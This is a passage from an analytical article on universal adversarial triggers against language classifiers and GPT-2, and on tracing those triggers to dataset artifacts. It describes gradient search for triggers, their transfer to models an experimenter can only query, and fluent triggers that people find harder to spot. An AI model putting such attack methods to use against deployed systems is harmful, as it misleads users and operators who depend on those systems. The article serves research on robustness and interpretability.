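| SNLI, contradiction | 79.8% | 61.5% | 47.2% |

On sentiment, the gradient search finds much stronger triggers than random sampling. On entailment examples, random sampling already lowers accuracy almost as far as the search can. Arockiaraj and colleagues found the same with single words, where the random word "sisters" cut accuracy on entailment examples from 91.0% to 0.6%. Near-zero accuracy on these examples is therefore weak evidence that the added word is special.

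### Sentiment classifiers

The main sentiment model in the 2019 paper by Wallace and colleagues was an LSTM with a fixed vector for each word. The search for a negative trigger returned the three-word sequence "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, so at least 66% of the positive reviews the model had labelled correctly must have switched. Accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger. With listed sentiment words excluded, the search found no single word that overrode the rest of the review in most cases.

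A second LSTM used ELMo, a 2018 method that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. That left no fixed list of word vectors to search, so Wallace and colleagues searched over characters and built a meaningless four-character "word".

The best figures for a later model come from a 2023 workshop paper, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, in which Subhash, Bialas and colleagues searched for triggers of five and ten tokens on DistilBERT.

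| Model | Trigger | Target label | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | zoning tapping fiennes | negative | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| LSTM | comedy comedy blutarsky | positive | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| LSTM with ELMo | u^{b | negative | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| LSTM with ELMo | m&s~ | positive | 90.1% | 52.2% |
| DistilBERT | five tokens | negative | 89.2% | 2.4% |
| DistilBERT | ten tokens | negative | 89.2% | 0.4% |
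| DistilBERT | five tokens | positive | 92.4% | 10% |
| DistilBERT | ten tokens | positive | 92.4% | 1.6% |

DistilBERT had learned from far more text than the LSTMs, and its higher starting accuracy didn't protect it from triggers. But the models can be compared only loosely. The DistilBERT triggers are longer, and Subhash and colleagues don't mention excluding sentiment words, so part of the effect may come from words that any reader would count as evidence. They also don't report a result for a single-token trigger.

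### Natural language inference

For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues added one word to the front of the hypothesis. They searched for this word using the averaged gradients of two models, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Decomposable Attention model (DA). They left a third model, DA-ELMo (DA with ELMo vectors), out of the search to test whether the attack transferred to it. The table gives each model's accuracy on the test set.

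| True label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | never | 0.50% | 1.07% | 0.15% |
| Entailment | sad | 1.51% | 0.50% | 0.71% |
| Entailment | scared | 1.13% | 0.74% | 1.01% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | none | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
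| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45%* | 13.61% |
| Neutral | average of five triggers | 3.77% | 16.05%* | 18.97% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | average of five triggers | 78.29% | 66.63% | 65.75% |

The starred figures conflict with another table in the same paper, which breaks down DA's predictions. There, 8.45% is the share of neutral examples that DA labels as *entailment* after "nobody" is added, and only 0.01% keep the neutral label. There is a similar mismatch in DA's starting accuracy on neutral examples, so its neutral results are uncertain.

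According to the paper's abstract, entailment accuracy falls from 89.94% to 0.55%. Both figures are averages over the three models, and the second matches the average for the trigger "championship". The average for "nobody" is 0.23%.

DA's accuracy is similar with "nobody" and "championship", but the two words shift its predictions towards different labels. The next table shows how often DA gave entailment examples each of the two wrong labels.

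| Added word | Labelled contradiction | Labelled neutral |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.96% | 8.58% |
| nobody | 99.43% | 0.42% |
| never | 95.90% | 3.03% |
| sad | 5.31% | 94.19% |
| scared | 4.96% | 94.30% |
| championship | 1.54% | 98.40% |

This breakdown is better evidence about a single word than the fall in accuracy, because a random word can also lower accuracy. "Nobody" moved nearly every example to one label, as a word that overrides the rest of the input should. The effect on neutral examples was similar, with DA labelling 91.54% of them as contradictions.

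The search failed in one direction, from contradiction to entailment. None of the five words it found for contradiction examples made DA predict entailment more than 3% of the time, and the other labels that changed became neutral. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associate entailment with words shared between premise and hypothesis, which a fixed trigger can't supply.

### Transfer to other models

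The search did not use DA-ELMo, yet DA-ELMo's accuracy on entailment and contradiction examples fell further than that of the two models the search did use. On neutral examples, ESIM's accuracy fell the most. An experimenter can therefore sometimes search for a trigger on a model they have built and use it to test a model they can only query. This was an easy case, however, because DA-ELMo has the same basic design and training data as DA.

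Song and colleagues transferred triggers between less similar models. One pair was an LSTM and a BERT classifier, both trained on SST, and the other was an LSTM trained on SST and an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on the model not used in the search.

| Search on | Test on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 13.9 | 51.2 |
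| BERT | LSTM | 41.3 | 25.3 |
| SST | IMDB | 28.9 | 18.1 |
| IMDB | SST | 33.7 | 30.1 |

Every trigger still had some effect when transferred, but a much smaller one. On the SST-trained LSTM itself, the weakest trigger that Song and colleagues list cut accuracy by 46 points on positive reviews and 63 on negative ones. A trigger that fails on a second model may still describe the first one correctly, so failure to transfer is no reason to discard it. Successful transfer suggests that the effect has the same cause in both models, which could be their data, their design or the ordinary meaning of the words.

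*MINIMAL* (2021) reports that triggers found without any dataset transfer well. The method first uses the trained model to generate artificial inputs typical of each label, then uses those inputs to search for a trigger. It suits an experimenter who has a model's parameters but not its data.

### Triggers that read like English

A string such as "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot because its words occur an average of only 14 times each in the SST training data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. Song and colleagues looked for triggers that would pass as normal text. They took a pre-trained generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and used the gradient to adjust those numbers instead of word vectors. Limiting how far the numbers could move kept the phrases fluent. They repeated this from 256 starting points and chose among the results using a score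 that combined classifier accuracy with fluency, as measured by GPT-2.

The phrase "combined energy efficiency" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 20.0%, and "but neither the" cut accuracy on positive ones from 89.0% to 43.0%. These natural triggers are weaker than the three-word triggers from the ordinary search, but people found them harder to spot. Raters judged 44% of texts with natural triggers to be natural, compared with 23% of texts with ordinary triggers and 83% of unaltered texts.

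Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the original search but filtered its candidates, allowing only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalising phrases that GPT-2 found improbable. Their paper is dated May 2026, but it lists no journal or conference, acknowledges a project mentor and cites nothing later than 2021, so it is best treated as an unreviewed project report. The best triggers cut accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. One of them, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is fluent but also plainly states the target label. The 4% is lower than the 8.6% from their search without the filter. Since a filter can only remove options, the unfiltered search must have missed better triggers. They measured all these accuracies on the development set.

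A fluent trigger matters more in practice, because a real review could contain "combined energy efficiency" by accident. But it is no easier to interpret, because the phrase's meaning doesn't explain why a sentiment classifier would respond to it. The experimenter still has to test its words one by one.

A fluent phrase can even be harder to interpret because it adds a meaning of its own. One natural trigger for SNLI is "he was jailed", which cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment examples to 0.06%. A premise about a woman playing the violin doesn't support a hypothesis that begins "he was jailed", so a careful person would withdraw the entailment label too.

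In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) searched for triggers that fool a fact checker, a RoBERTa classifier that decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. The strongest one-word triggers included "nothing" and "nobody", which they point out can make "refutes" the correct answer. They then added a second goal to the search, favoring triggers that a separate model rated as leaving the claim's meaning unchanged. On supported claims, the ten best triggers from the original search cut the fact checker's average F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, from 0.938 to 0.060. With the second goal, the average fell only to 0.702. Much of the original effect apparently came from words that changed the claim's meaning.

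The automatic check was imperfect, since "never" passed it and still cut the score to 0.048. Having people relabel a sample of texts that contain the trigger would separate a classifier's mistakes from reasonable label changes more directly.

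## Tracing a trigger to the training data

Putting "nobody" in front of a hypothesis makes an SNLI model predict contradiction almost every time. The attack doesn't show where the model learned this, so the obvious next step is to check the training data. If nearly all the training hypotheses that contain "nobody" are labeled contradiction, a model can reduce its error by linking the word to the label, without comparing the hypothesis with the premise. Such a link is a dataset artifact if it comes from how people made the data and not from the task.

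To find out whether a trigger reflects an artifact, an experimenter counts how often the word occurs with each label and compares those counts with the counts for other words. A lopsided count isn't enough to show an artifact, because some words occur mostly with one label for a good reason. The experimenter also has to work out why the counts are lopsided, and researchers disagree about which reasons make a link between a word and a label an artifact.

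### Pointwise mutual information

The usual score for a word and a label is their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = ln( p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) )

Here p(word, label) is the share of training examples that contain the word and have the label. If the word and the label were unrelated, this share would equal p(word) × p(label), and the PMI would be 0. A positive PMI means that they occur together more often than expected by chance. With three equally common labels, the PMI can be at most ln 3, or about 1.10, which a word reaches when it occurs with only one label.

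Suppose that in such a dataset the word "absent" occurs in 600 hypotheses, 590 of them contradictions, and "zither" occurs in three, all contradictions. The share for "absent" is 2.95 times the one-third expected by chance, so its PMI is ln 2.95 = 1.08. The PMI of "zither" is ln 3 = 1.10, so it ranks above "absent" on far weaker evidence. A word that occurs three times and has no link to the labels has about a 1 in 27 chance of appearing only in contradictions, so some of the thousands of rare words in a large vocabulary will score this high by chance.

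In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) kept rare words from filling the top of the list by adding 100 to every count of a word with a label. With this smoothing, "absent" has 690 contradictions out of 900 and a PMI of ln 2.3 = 0.83. "Zither" has 103 out of 303, and its PMI drops to 0.02.

Smoothed PMI still overlooks common words that lean only slightly towards one label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test statistic instead. If a share p of the n examples with a word have a certain label, then for three equally common labels

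z = (p − 1/3) / √( (1/3 × 2/3) / n )

The table adds a third invented word, "with", which occurs in 30,000 hypotheses, 38% of them contradictions.

| Word | Hypotheses | Contradictions | PMI | Smoothed PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | 600 | 590 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 33.8 |
| zither | 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| with | 30,000 | 11,400 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 17.1 |

Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words from SNLI at a significance level of 0.01, corrected for the number of words, which corresponds to a z of about 5. "With" would pass this test easily and "zither" would fail it. In SNLI itself, they found many more words linked to a label than a PMI ranking suggests, including "for" and "to" with neutral and "there" with entailment. PMI is better for finding words strong enough to act as triggers, while z also detects weak links supported by many examples.

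Other scores weight PMI by frequency, which can push uninformative common words to the top. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reduces this effect by taking the logarithm of the frequency. Among the 15 word pairs that the original score linked most strongly to contradiction, only "nobody is" was an explicit negation. With the logarithm, the top 15 included more negations, and every pair occurred with contradiction more than 85% of the time.

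### How SNLI acquired its give-away words

Crowdworkers wrote SNLI's hypotheses. Each saw a photo caption as the premise and had to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions included an example for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral one described puppies running "to catch a stick".

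Gururangan and colleagues found the same habits throughout the dataset. "Outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words with the highest PMI for entailment, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" are typical of neutral hypotheses. To write contradictions, workers often used a negation such as "nobody" or "no", or described the person in the photo as asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" is also linked to contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

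Training a classifier on the hypotheses alone directly measures how much such habits reveal. Without the premise, the classifier can't determine how the two sentences are related, so any accuracy above the share of the most common label must come from clues in the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% on SNLI with a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, where always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied premises, they reached about 53%.

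Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently obtained 69.0% accuracy on SNLI with a neural network. On six of the ten datasets they tried, their network did better than always guessing the most common label. The improvement was largest on SNLI, where people had written the hypotheses. The network did no better than that guess on the other four datasets, which people had labelled or researchers had converted from other tasks.

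Poliak and colleagues also list the words most specific to each label. In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurs in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions, and "sleeping" in 108, of which 88% are contradictions. In MPE, a dataset where the hypothesis-only network showed no gain, most of the listed words occur with their label 50% to 67% of the time.

Good hypothesis-only accuracy isn't always due to an artifact. One of the ten datasets asks whether something in a sentence was sentient, and a model can guess that experts were and a campaign wasn't. Poliak and colleagues regard this as knowledge about the world rather than a clue left by a crowdworker's habit. An artifact can also be something other than a word, such as the length of the hypothesis. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

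To see whether full models used these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had labelled incorrectly. ESIM, one of the models that Wallace and colleagues later attacked, scored 92.6% on the easy examples and 71.3% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that ESIM relied on the clues, although the hard examples may be more difficult for other reasons. ESIM still scored far above chance on the hard examples, where the clues were unhelpful or misleading, so it must have learned something about how the sentences relate.

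Researchers still use this test. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds its hypothesis-only model on ELECTRA, a pre-trained network. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) applies a similar test to benchmarks for large language models by training simple classifiers to predict the answers from single words and word pairs in the prompts.

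### Whether the SNLI triggers match the artifacts

Wallace and colleagues ranked every hypothesis word in SNLI by its smoothed PMI with each label. They then found the percentile rank of ten triggers for each target label. "Nobody" had the highest PMI of any word with contradiction.

| Target label | Triggers above the 95th percentile | Remaining triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 10 of 10 | none |
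| Neutral | 8 of 10 | underpaid (75.24), adoptive (27.23) |
| Entailment | 5 of 10 | calories (84.84), abilities (69.45), exert (60.13), environments (30.84), conspicuous (22.10) |

Of the 30 triggers, 23 rank above the 95th percentile. If triggers were unrelated to the artifacts, only about one in 20 would. The match is weakest for entailment, which was also the hardest label for the search to produce. "Conspicuous" may be on the list only because no strong entailment trigger existed.

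The low percentiles are also hard to interpret for rare words. After smoothing, a word that occurs only once has a PMI with entailment of 0.007 if it occurs in an entailment hypothesis and −0.003 if it occurs in a neutral one. So many rare words have a PMI close to zero that one hypothesis can move a word far up or down the ranking. A percentile of 22 is therefore not good evidence that "conspicuous" has a negative link with entailment unless the word is fairly common.

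Wallace and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing words by PMI and trying them as triggers. They put each of three words with a high PMI for contradiction in front of entailed hypotheses. The accuracy of the Decomposable Attention model (DA) on these examples fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". They conclude that SNLI models' high sensitivity to artifacts makes the models vulnerable to triggers.

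The reverse test is less convincing than these figures suggest, because it had no control, and Arockiaraj and colleagues later did as much damage with an arbitrary word. The direction of the errors is better evidence. Without a trigger, DA labelled 8.61% of neutral examples as contradictions. That share rose to 84.03% with "sleeping" in front of the hypothesis and 85.06% with "sleeps". A link between sleep and contradiction in the training data predicts this error, but a general sensitivity to stray words doesn't.

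Even a close match between triggers and artifacts is only a correlation across words. To show that the link in the data caused the model's behaviour, researchers have to change the data, for example by planting a word, and retrain the model.

### Why contradictions resisted

Wallace and colleagues suspected that contradictions resisted triggers because models treat words shared between premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment. They did not test this, but a model could easily learn the habit from the training data. According to Gururangan and colleagues, 8.8% of entailed SNLI hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. About 96% of the hypotheses with this property are therefore entailments, and its PMI with entailment is about 1.05, nearly the maximum.

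A ranking of single words can't detect this artifact, because it is a relation between two sentences. The artifact could also explain why almost any added word lowers accuracy on entailment examples. Adding a word that isn't in the premise reduces the overlap, which removes some of the evidence for entailment whatever the word means.

Later experiments on other models support the idea but leave the size of the effect uncertain. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of pairs in which every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. BERT labelled 99.2% of the entailments correctly but only 12.9% of the non-entailments. But on ordinary MultiNLI pairs with more than 80% word overlap, it labelled 82.5% of the non-entailments correctly. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as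 the passive voice, so some of BERT's errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than word overlap.

### Question answering, where PMI explains little

For SQuAD questions beginning with "where", one trigger that Wallace and colleagues put in front of the passage was "; into where : new york people where where". An attack succeeds only if the system returns exactly the target answer, "new york".

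The model's output here is a piece of the passage, not a label, so Wallace and colleagues instead computed the PMI between the type of question and the four tokens on each side of every correct answer in the data. Some trigger words have an obvious source, such as "because", which has the highest PMI of any token before the answer to a "why" question. But the same trigger contains "how", which never occurs in that position, and the "when" trigger contains "evergreen", which never occurs close after an answer to a "when" question.

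They then made new triggers by placing randomly chosen high-PMI words around the target answers, and kept the best of 20 for each question type. The table compares these with the original triggers and several altered versions, using the percentage of successful attacks on BiDAF, the network used in the search.

| Version of the trigger | Why | Who | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6 | 34.4 | 39.4 | 42.9 |
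| Wanted answer alone | 0.6 | 13.8 | 28.6 | 16.9 |
| Answer with high-PMI words | 0.0 | 25.5 | 29.1 | 19.9 |
| Shuffled, average of ten | 1.7 | 27.8 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| Shuffled, best of ten | 6.5 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 40.8 |
| Moved to the end of the passage | 37.4 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 31.6 |

High-PMI words helped noticeably only for "who" questions. Compared with using the target answer alone, they added at most three percentage points for "when" and "where" questions and nothing for "why" questions. The words that commonly surround an answer therefore account for only a small part of these triggers' success.

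Word order also affects a trigger's success, and PMI ignores it. Wallace and colleagues write that the best shuffled version of a trigger succeeds nearly as often as the original. This is true of three triggers, but no shuffled version of the "why" trigger had a success rate above 6.5%. The success rates of the "who" and "when" triggers fell by more than half when the triggers were placed at the end of the passage.

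The target answer matters less than the words around it. When the researchers replaced "new york" with "los angeles" in another "where" trigger and kept the rest unchanged, the success rate rose from 46.7% to 49.2%. This suggests that the surrounding words make the system treat whatever they enclose as the type of answer a "where" question calls for.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 96.0% of "why" questions. A bare "when?" has no correct answer, so these are not errors in the usual sense. But most passages contain other dates, and BiDAF still selected the one in the trigger every time. The success rates on full questions are far lower, so the rest of the question evidently makes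 the network less likely to select the trigger's answer.

Some trigger words matter only to the network used in the search. Removing any token lowered the success rate on BiDAF, but shortening the "where" trigger to "where new york where where where" raised the success rate from 30.7% to 51.3% on a version of BiDAF with ELMo vectors. Words that raise the success rate on one network but lower it on another with the same training data are unlikely to reflect a simple artifact of those data.

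### Triggers that look like nonsense

The sentiment trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is even harder to trace because its words are so rare. Suppose a word occurs 14 times, the average for these three, always in negative reviews, in a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Its PMI is ln 2 = 0.69, but adding 100 to each count reduces it to 0.06, so the smoothing that made the SNLI lists readable would hide the word. An experimenter has to look at the raw counts and the reviews, and even then may be unable to distinguish a learned link from an accident of training.

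Character strings such as "u^{b", which fooled the sentiment model with ELMo vectors, probably do not appear in the training data. If so, the explanation must involve how the network represents unfamiliar input.

To explain a trigger that makes GPT-2 generate racist text, Subhash and colleagues suggest that a trigger works like a point in the space of the model's internal vectors. In their account, the search is for tokens that take the model to the region where the target text lies, so a meaningless string can work if its vector falls in that region.

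To test this, they collected ten groups of sentences, including four variants of the trigger, the racist text used to find it, other racist text, positive sentences about racial groups, and sentences on unrelated subjects such as climate change. They averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors over the tokens of each sentence, then used UMAP to compress the averages from 768 numbers to as few as three. The trigger variants lay close to both kinds of racist text and farther from the other groups. The pattern held for compressed vectors of up to 250 numbers and for several measures of distance.

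Triggers on two other topics gave a less clear result. A trigger meant to produce text supporting a flat Earth was close to such text, but also to sentences opposing the idea. A trigger meant to produce text against vaccination was likewise close to both sides. Neither trigger reliably made the model take the intended side. This fits the proposal, because a vector close to both sides of a subject would lead the model to the subject without favoring either side.

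The evidence shows where the triggers lie, but not that their position causes the output. Subhash and colleagues did not move a vector towards or away from the racist text to see whether the output changed. The four variants of the original trigger also share most of their words, so they amount to little more than one example. Much of that trigger's effect depends on its last word, an ordinary word that names a racial group. Of the 24 possible orders of the trigger's four words, six produced coherent racist text, and five of those had this word last. When the researchers replaced it with each of 100 random English words in turn, only five of the resulting strings produced problematic text.

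The proposal leaves classifiers for future work. If it covered them, it would explain how the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" acts on a network, but not which training examples put those words in that region.

### When a link between a word and a label is spurious

Researchers call a correlation spurious when a model shouldn't rely on it. "Nobody" in SNLI looks like an obvious case. Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" shouldn't predict a positive review on its own, because it can occur in a negation or a sarcastic remark. They call a task a competency problem if all the labels are equally likely given any single word.

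They accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants an accurate classifier. Their claim is about testing whether a machine understands how a text expresses sentiment. If single words predict the label, a model can pass that test without combining words. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the data are meant for building a classifier or for testing understanding.

Gardner and colleagues also model how such correlations arise. Suppose there are two equally likely labels, and a person making a dataset rejects a share r of the negative examples that contain "amazing". For every 100 positive examples with the word, 100 × (1 − r) negative ones remain, so the share of positive examples is

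p(positive | amazing) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the share is two-thirds, no matter how many examples the person collects. A larger dataset only makes the imbalance easier to detect, because z grows with the square root of the number of examples. When the researchers used only a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words passed the test.

Models learn these weaker links too. For each SNLI label, Gardner and colleagues selected the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word alone to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The label's average probability was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. Many of these words would be too weak to work as triggers, so a failed trigger search doesn't mean that a model is unaffected by the artifacts in its data. A single word is a very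 unnatural input, though, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may respond differently to the same words in a sentence.

Eisenstein (2022, *Informativeness and Invariance*) replied that not all of these correlations deserve the same treatment. Suppose reviewers in some dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" are linked to positive reviews. In "The pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" preserves the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. Other reviewers might well dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" as a criticism. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

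Counts alone can't separate the two cases, and Eisenstein shows that they can also miss a word that matters. Take a dataset made up of four equally common sentences:

- "The pizza was delicious" (positive)
- "The pizza wasn't disappointing" (positive)
- "The pizza was disappointing" (negative)
- "The pizza wasn't delicious" (negative)

"Delicious" occurs once with each label, so its PMI with both is 0. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" changes the correct label every time. This dataset is perfect by the definition of a competency problem, although real text almost never has the balance this requires. Eisenstein concludes that defining a spurious correlation requires knowledge of the task. He recommends focusing on words that are linked to a label but could change without affecting the correct answer, such as an actor's name in a film review.

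"Nobody" and "not" don't fit that description, because removing a negation often changes the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish irrelevant words from words that are necessary but not sufficient for the correct label, regardless of the label a model gives. A director's name is irrelevant, so a good model should keep its prediction when someone swaps the name for another. But a good model should often change its prediction when a negation is removed, so relying on the negation is a fault only if it determines the prediction regardless of the rest of the text.

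Joshi and colleagues found that repairing a model by erasing a feature from its internal representation worked when the feature was irrelevant but did significant damage when it was necessary. Changing the data instead can create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" would leave the word occurring mostly with the other two labels. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues more generally that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place and too much discards meaningful information.

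"Nobody" is linked to contradiction partly for a legitimate reason, because the word can make a hypothesis false, and partly for an artificial one, because crowdworkers used it as a shortcut. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. The dispute over definitions makes little practical difference for a strong trigger. "The platform is empty" entails "Nobody is on the platform", so a model that predicts contradiction whenever "nobody" appears is wrong under any of the definitions. The definitions matter more for a word like "amazing", which influences a model's prediction without determining it.

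### Why "Chicago" predicts deceptive reviews

Sometimes a word clearly predicts a label in the training data, but the reason is unknown. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines such a word in 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half genuine and half written by paid crowdworkers who had to invent a stay. A logistic regression on single words detected the invented reviews with an F1 score of 0.88. "Chicago" was one of 14 words that consistently predicted deception, even though every review was about a Chicago hotel.

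The researchers gave large language models a list of 30 predictive words and asked what writing habits might explain them. The models' explanation for "Chicago" was that invented reviews tend to mention prominent names, such as the hotel's full name and its city, while genuine reviews refer to nearby streets and landmarks. This would also explain why "street" and "river" predicted genuine reviews.

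Since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, Qu and colleagues checked its suggestions against data. They trained classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier that used single words was right 74.0% of the time. Adding scores for how well each review matched the suggested habits raised accuracy to 77.9%, compared with 71.7% for the scores alone.

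This test covered nine suggested habits together, so it can't show that the one about names is correct. More direct evidence comes from a classifier the researchers trained on the reviews from the other three cities. The names of those cities were among its strongest signs of deception, as the explanation predicts. This is evidence that "Chicago" stood for a wider habit of naming the city.

People rarely work out such a reason for themselves. All eight interview participants were confused when they saw only the highlighted words, and some made up explanations with no basis in the classifier. The suggested habits gave them something to compare with their own judgement. But Qu and colleagues caution that an explanation supported by the data may still not describe the model faithfully, because their classifier could not recognise a habit of dropping names and only gave a weight to "Chicago".

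The habit may itself be an artifact. Crowdworkers wrote all the invented reviews for a dataset, much as they did SNLI's hypotheses. If people who write fake reviews for a living name the city less often, "Chicago" will not predict deception in their reviews, even though the explanation for the link in this dataset is right.

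## Checking whether the model relies on the word

To show that a model relied on "nobody" in a hypothesis that already contained it, an experimenter has to delete the word, swap it, insert it elsewhere, or retrain the model on data where the word no longer predicts the label. A count can show only that "nobody" goes with one label in the training data, and a trigger search can show only that adding the word changes a model's predictions.

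### Deleting the word

The simplest test removes the word and runs the model again. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the importance of a word w in a text x as the resulting fall in the probability of the original label y:

p(y | x) − p(y | x without w)

Suppose deleting "superb" from "A slow film, but Okafor is superb in it" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.94 to 0.31. The word's importance is the difference, 0.63, and the label changes, which supports the claim that the word was necessary.

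Deleting a word can also change the model's output by breaking the sentence. Most deletions leave text unlike anything in the training data, so the model may be reacting to the damage. Using BERT's mask token instead doesn't fully solve this because, as Balkır and colleagues point out, BERT saw that token during its original training but not while learning the classification task. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally counts word scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of altering the input and the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. An experimenter who can't meet the second condition can at least delete other words from the same text, one at a time. If deleting "film" lowers the probability as much as deleting "superb", the drop doesn't show that the model relies on "superb" in particular.

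Removing a word can also change the correct label, especially when the word is a negation. Gururangan and colleagues quote an SNLI example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and the hypothesis, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks," contradicts it. Without "not", the hypothesis no longer contradicts the premise, so a changed label wouldn't show that the model used the word as a shortcut.

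The opposite error occurs when other words support the same decision as the deleted one, as in the review with eight words of praise. For this reason, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) deletes words only from sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words. A second such word would preserve the sentiment after the first was deleted.

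### Swapping it for a neutral word

Replacing the word keeps the sentence complete. The claim that the model relies on the word is supported if the label changes for most of a varied set of neutral substitutes but stays the same when the experimenter replaces other words in the same text.

The main danger is choosing a substitute that is itself evidence for a label. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds examples by replacing the most influential word with one that suggests the second most probable label, such as changing "hate" to "love". This suits the paper's purpose of training models to explain themselves, but it would be a poor test of reliance. The swap removes evidence for one label and adds evidence for another, so the label could change even if the original word had little effect.

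A language model can generate neutral substitutes, but it may put the original word back. Balkır and colleagues cite a finding that BERT predicts a hidden word correctly about half the time. If half of the swaps restore the original, a word whose removal always changes the label will appear to matter only half the time. Predictable words therefore get low scores whatever their real effect, unless the experimenter excludes the original word from the candidates.

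### Inserting it elsewhere

Inserting the word into inputs that lack it tests whether the word overrides the rest of the input. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, run the same test with marks on images. They take images that lack the mark and that the model does not assign to the class of interest, add the mark, and measure the share that the model then assigns to that class. They call a model "spurious" if this share is above 0.85 and "normal" if it is below 0.1 for every class and every mark they tested.

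Testing a word requires the same controls as testing a trigger. The word has to move a much larger share of texts to the predicted label than random words inserted in the same place do, and people should relabel a sample of the altered texts.

### How many ordinary predictions a trigger can explain

Even a convincing insertion test shows little about how a model behaves on ordinary inputs, because the experimenter added the word. Suppose "nobody" occurs in 10 of 10,000 test hypotheses. A trigger experiment could insert it into every entailment example and change nearly all of the model's predictions for them. In the original test set, though, the word can directly affect at most 10 predictions, so if the model is 89% accurate, "nobody" can directly cause at most 10 of its 1,100 errors.

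The true number is probably lower. If n inputs contain the word and removing it changes the label in a share d of them, the word was necessary for

n × d

predictions. With n = 10 and d = 0.7, that is seven predictions out of 10,000. Some of those seven may also be correct, because many hypotheses with "nobody" really are contradictions.

A common word can affect more predictions than a rare one and still be useless as a trigger. Suppose "with" occurs in 3,000 of the hypotheses and changes the predicted label in 2% of them. That is 60 predictions, over eight times as many as for "nobody", but a trigger search would never select "with".

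The limit of 10 covers only the direct effect of one word's presence in the input. A hundred rare words with similar links could together affect up to 1,000 predictions. Training on "nobody" may also have changed how the model treats "no one", and deleting "nobody" from the input can't reveal that. The limit also doesn't hold if an attacker can choose the inputs, because they can add a rare word as often as they like.

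### Retraining with the link broken

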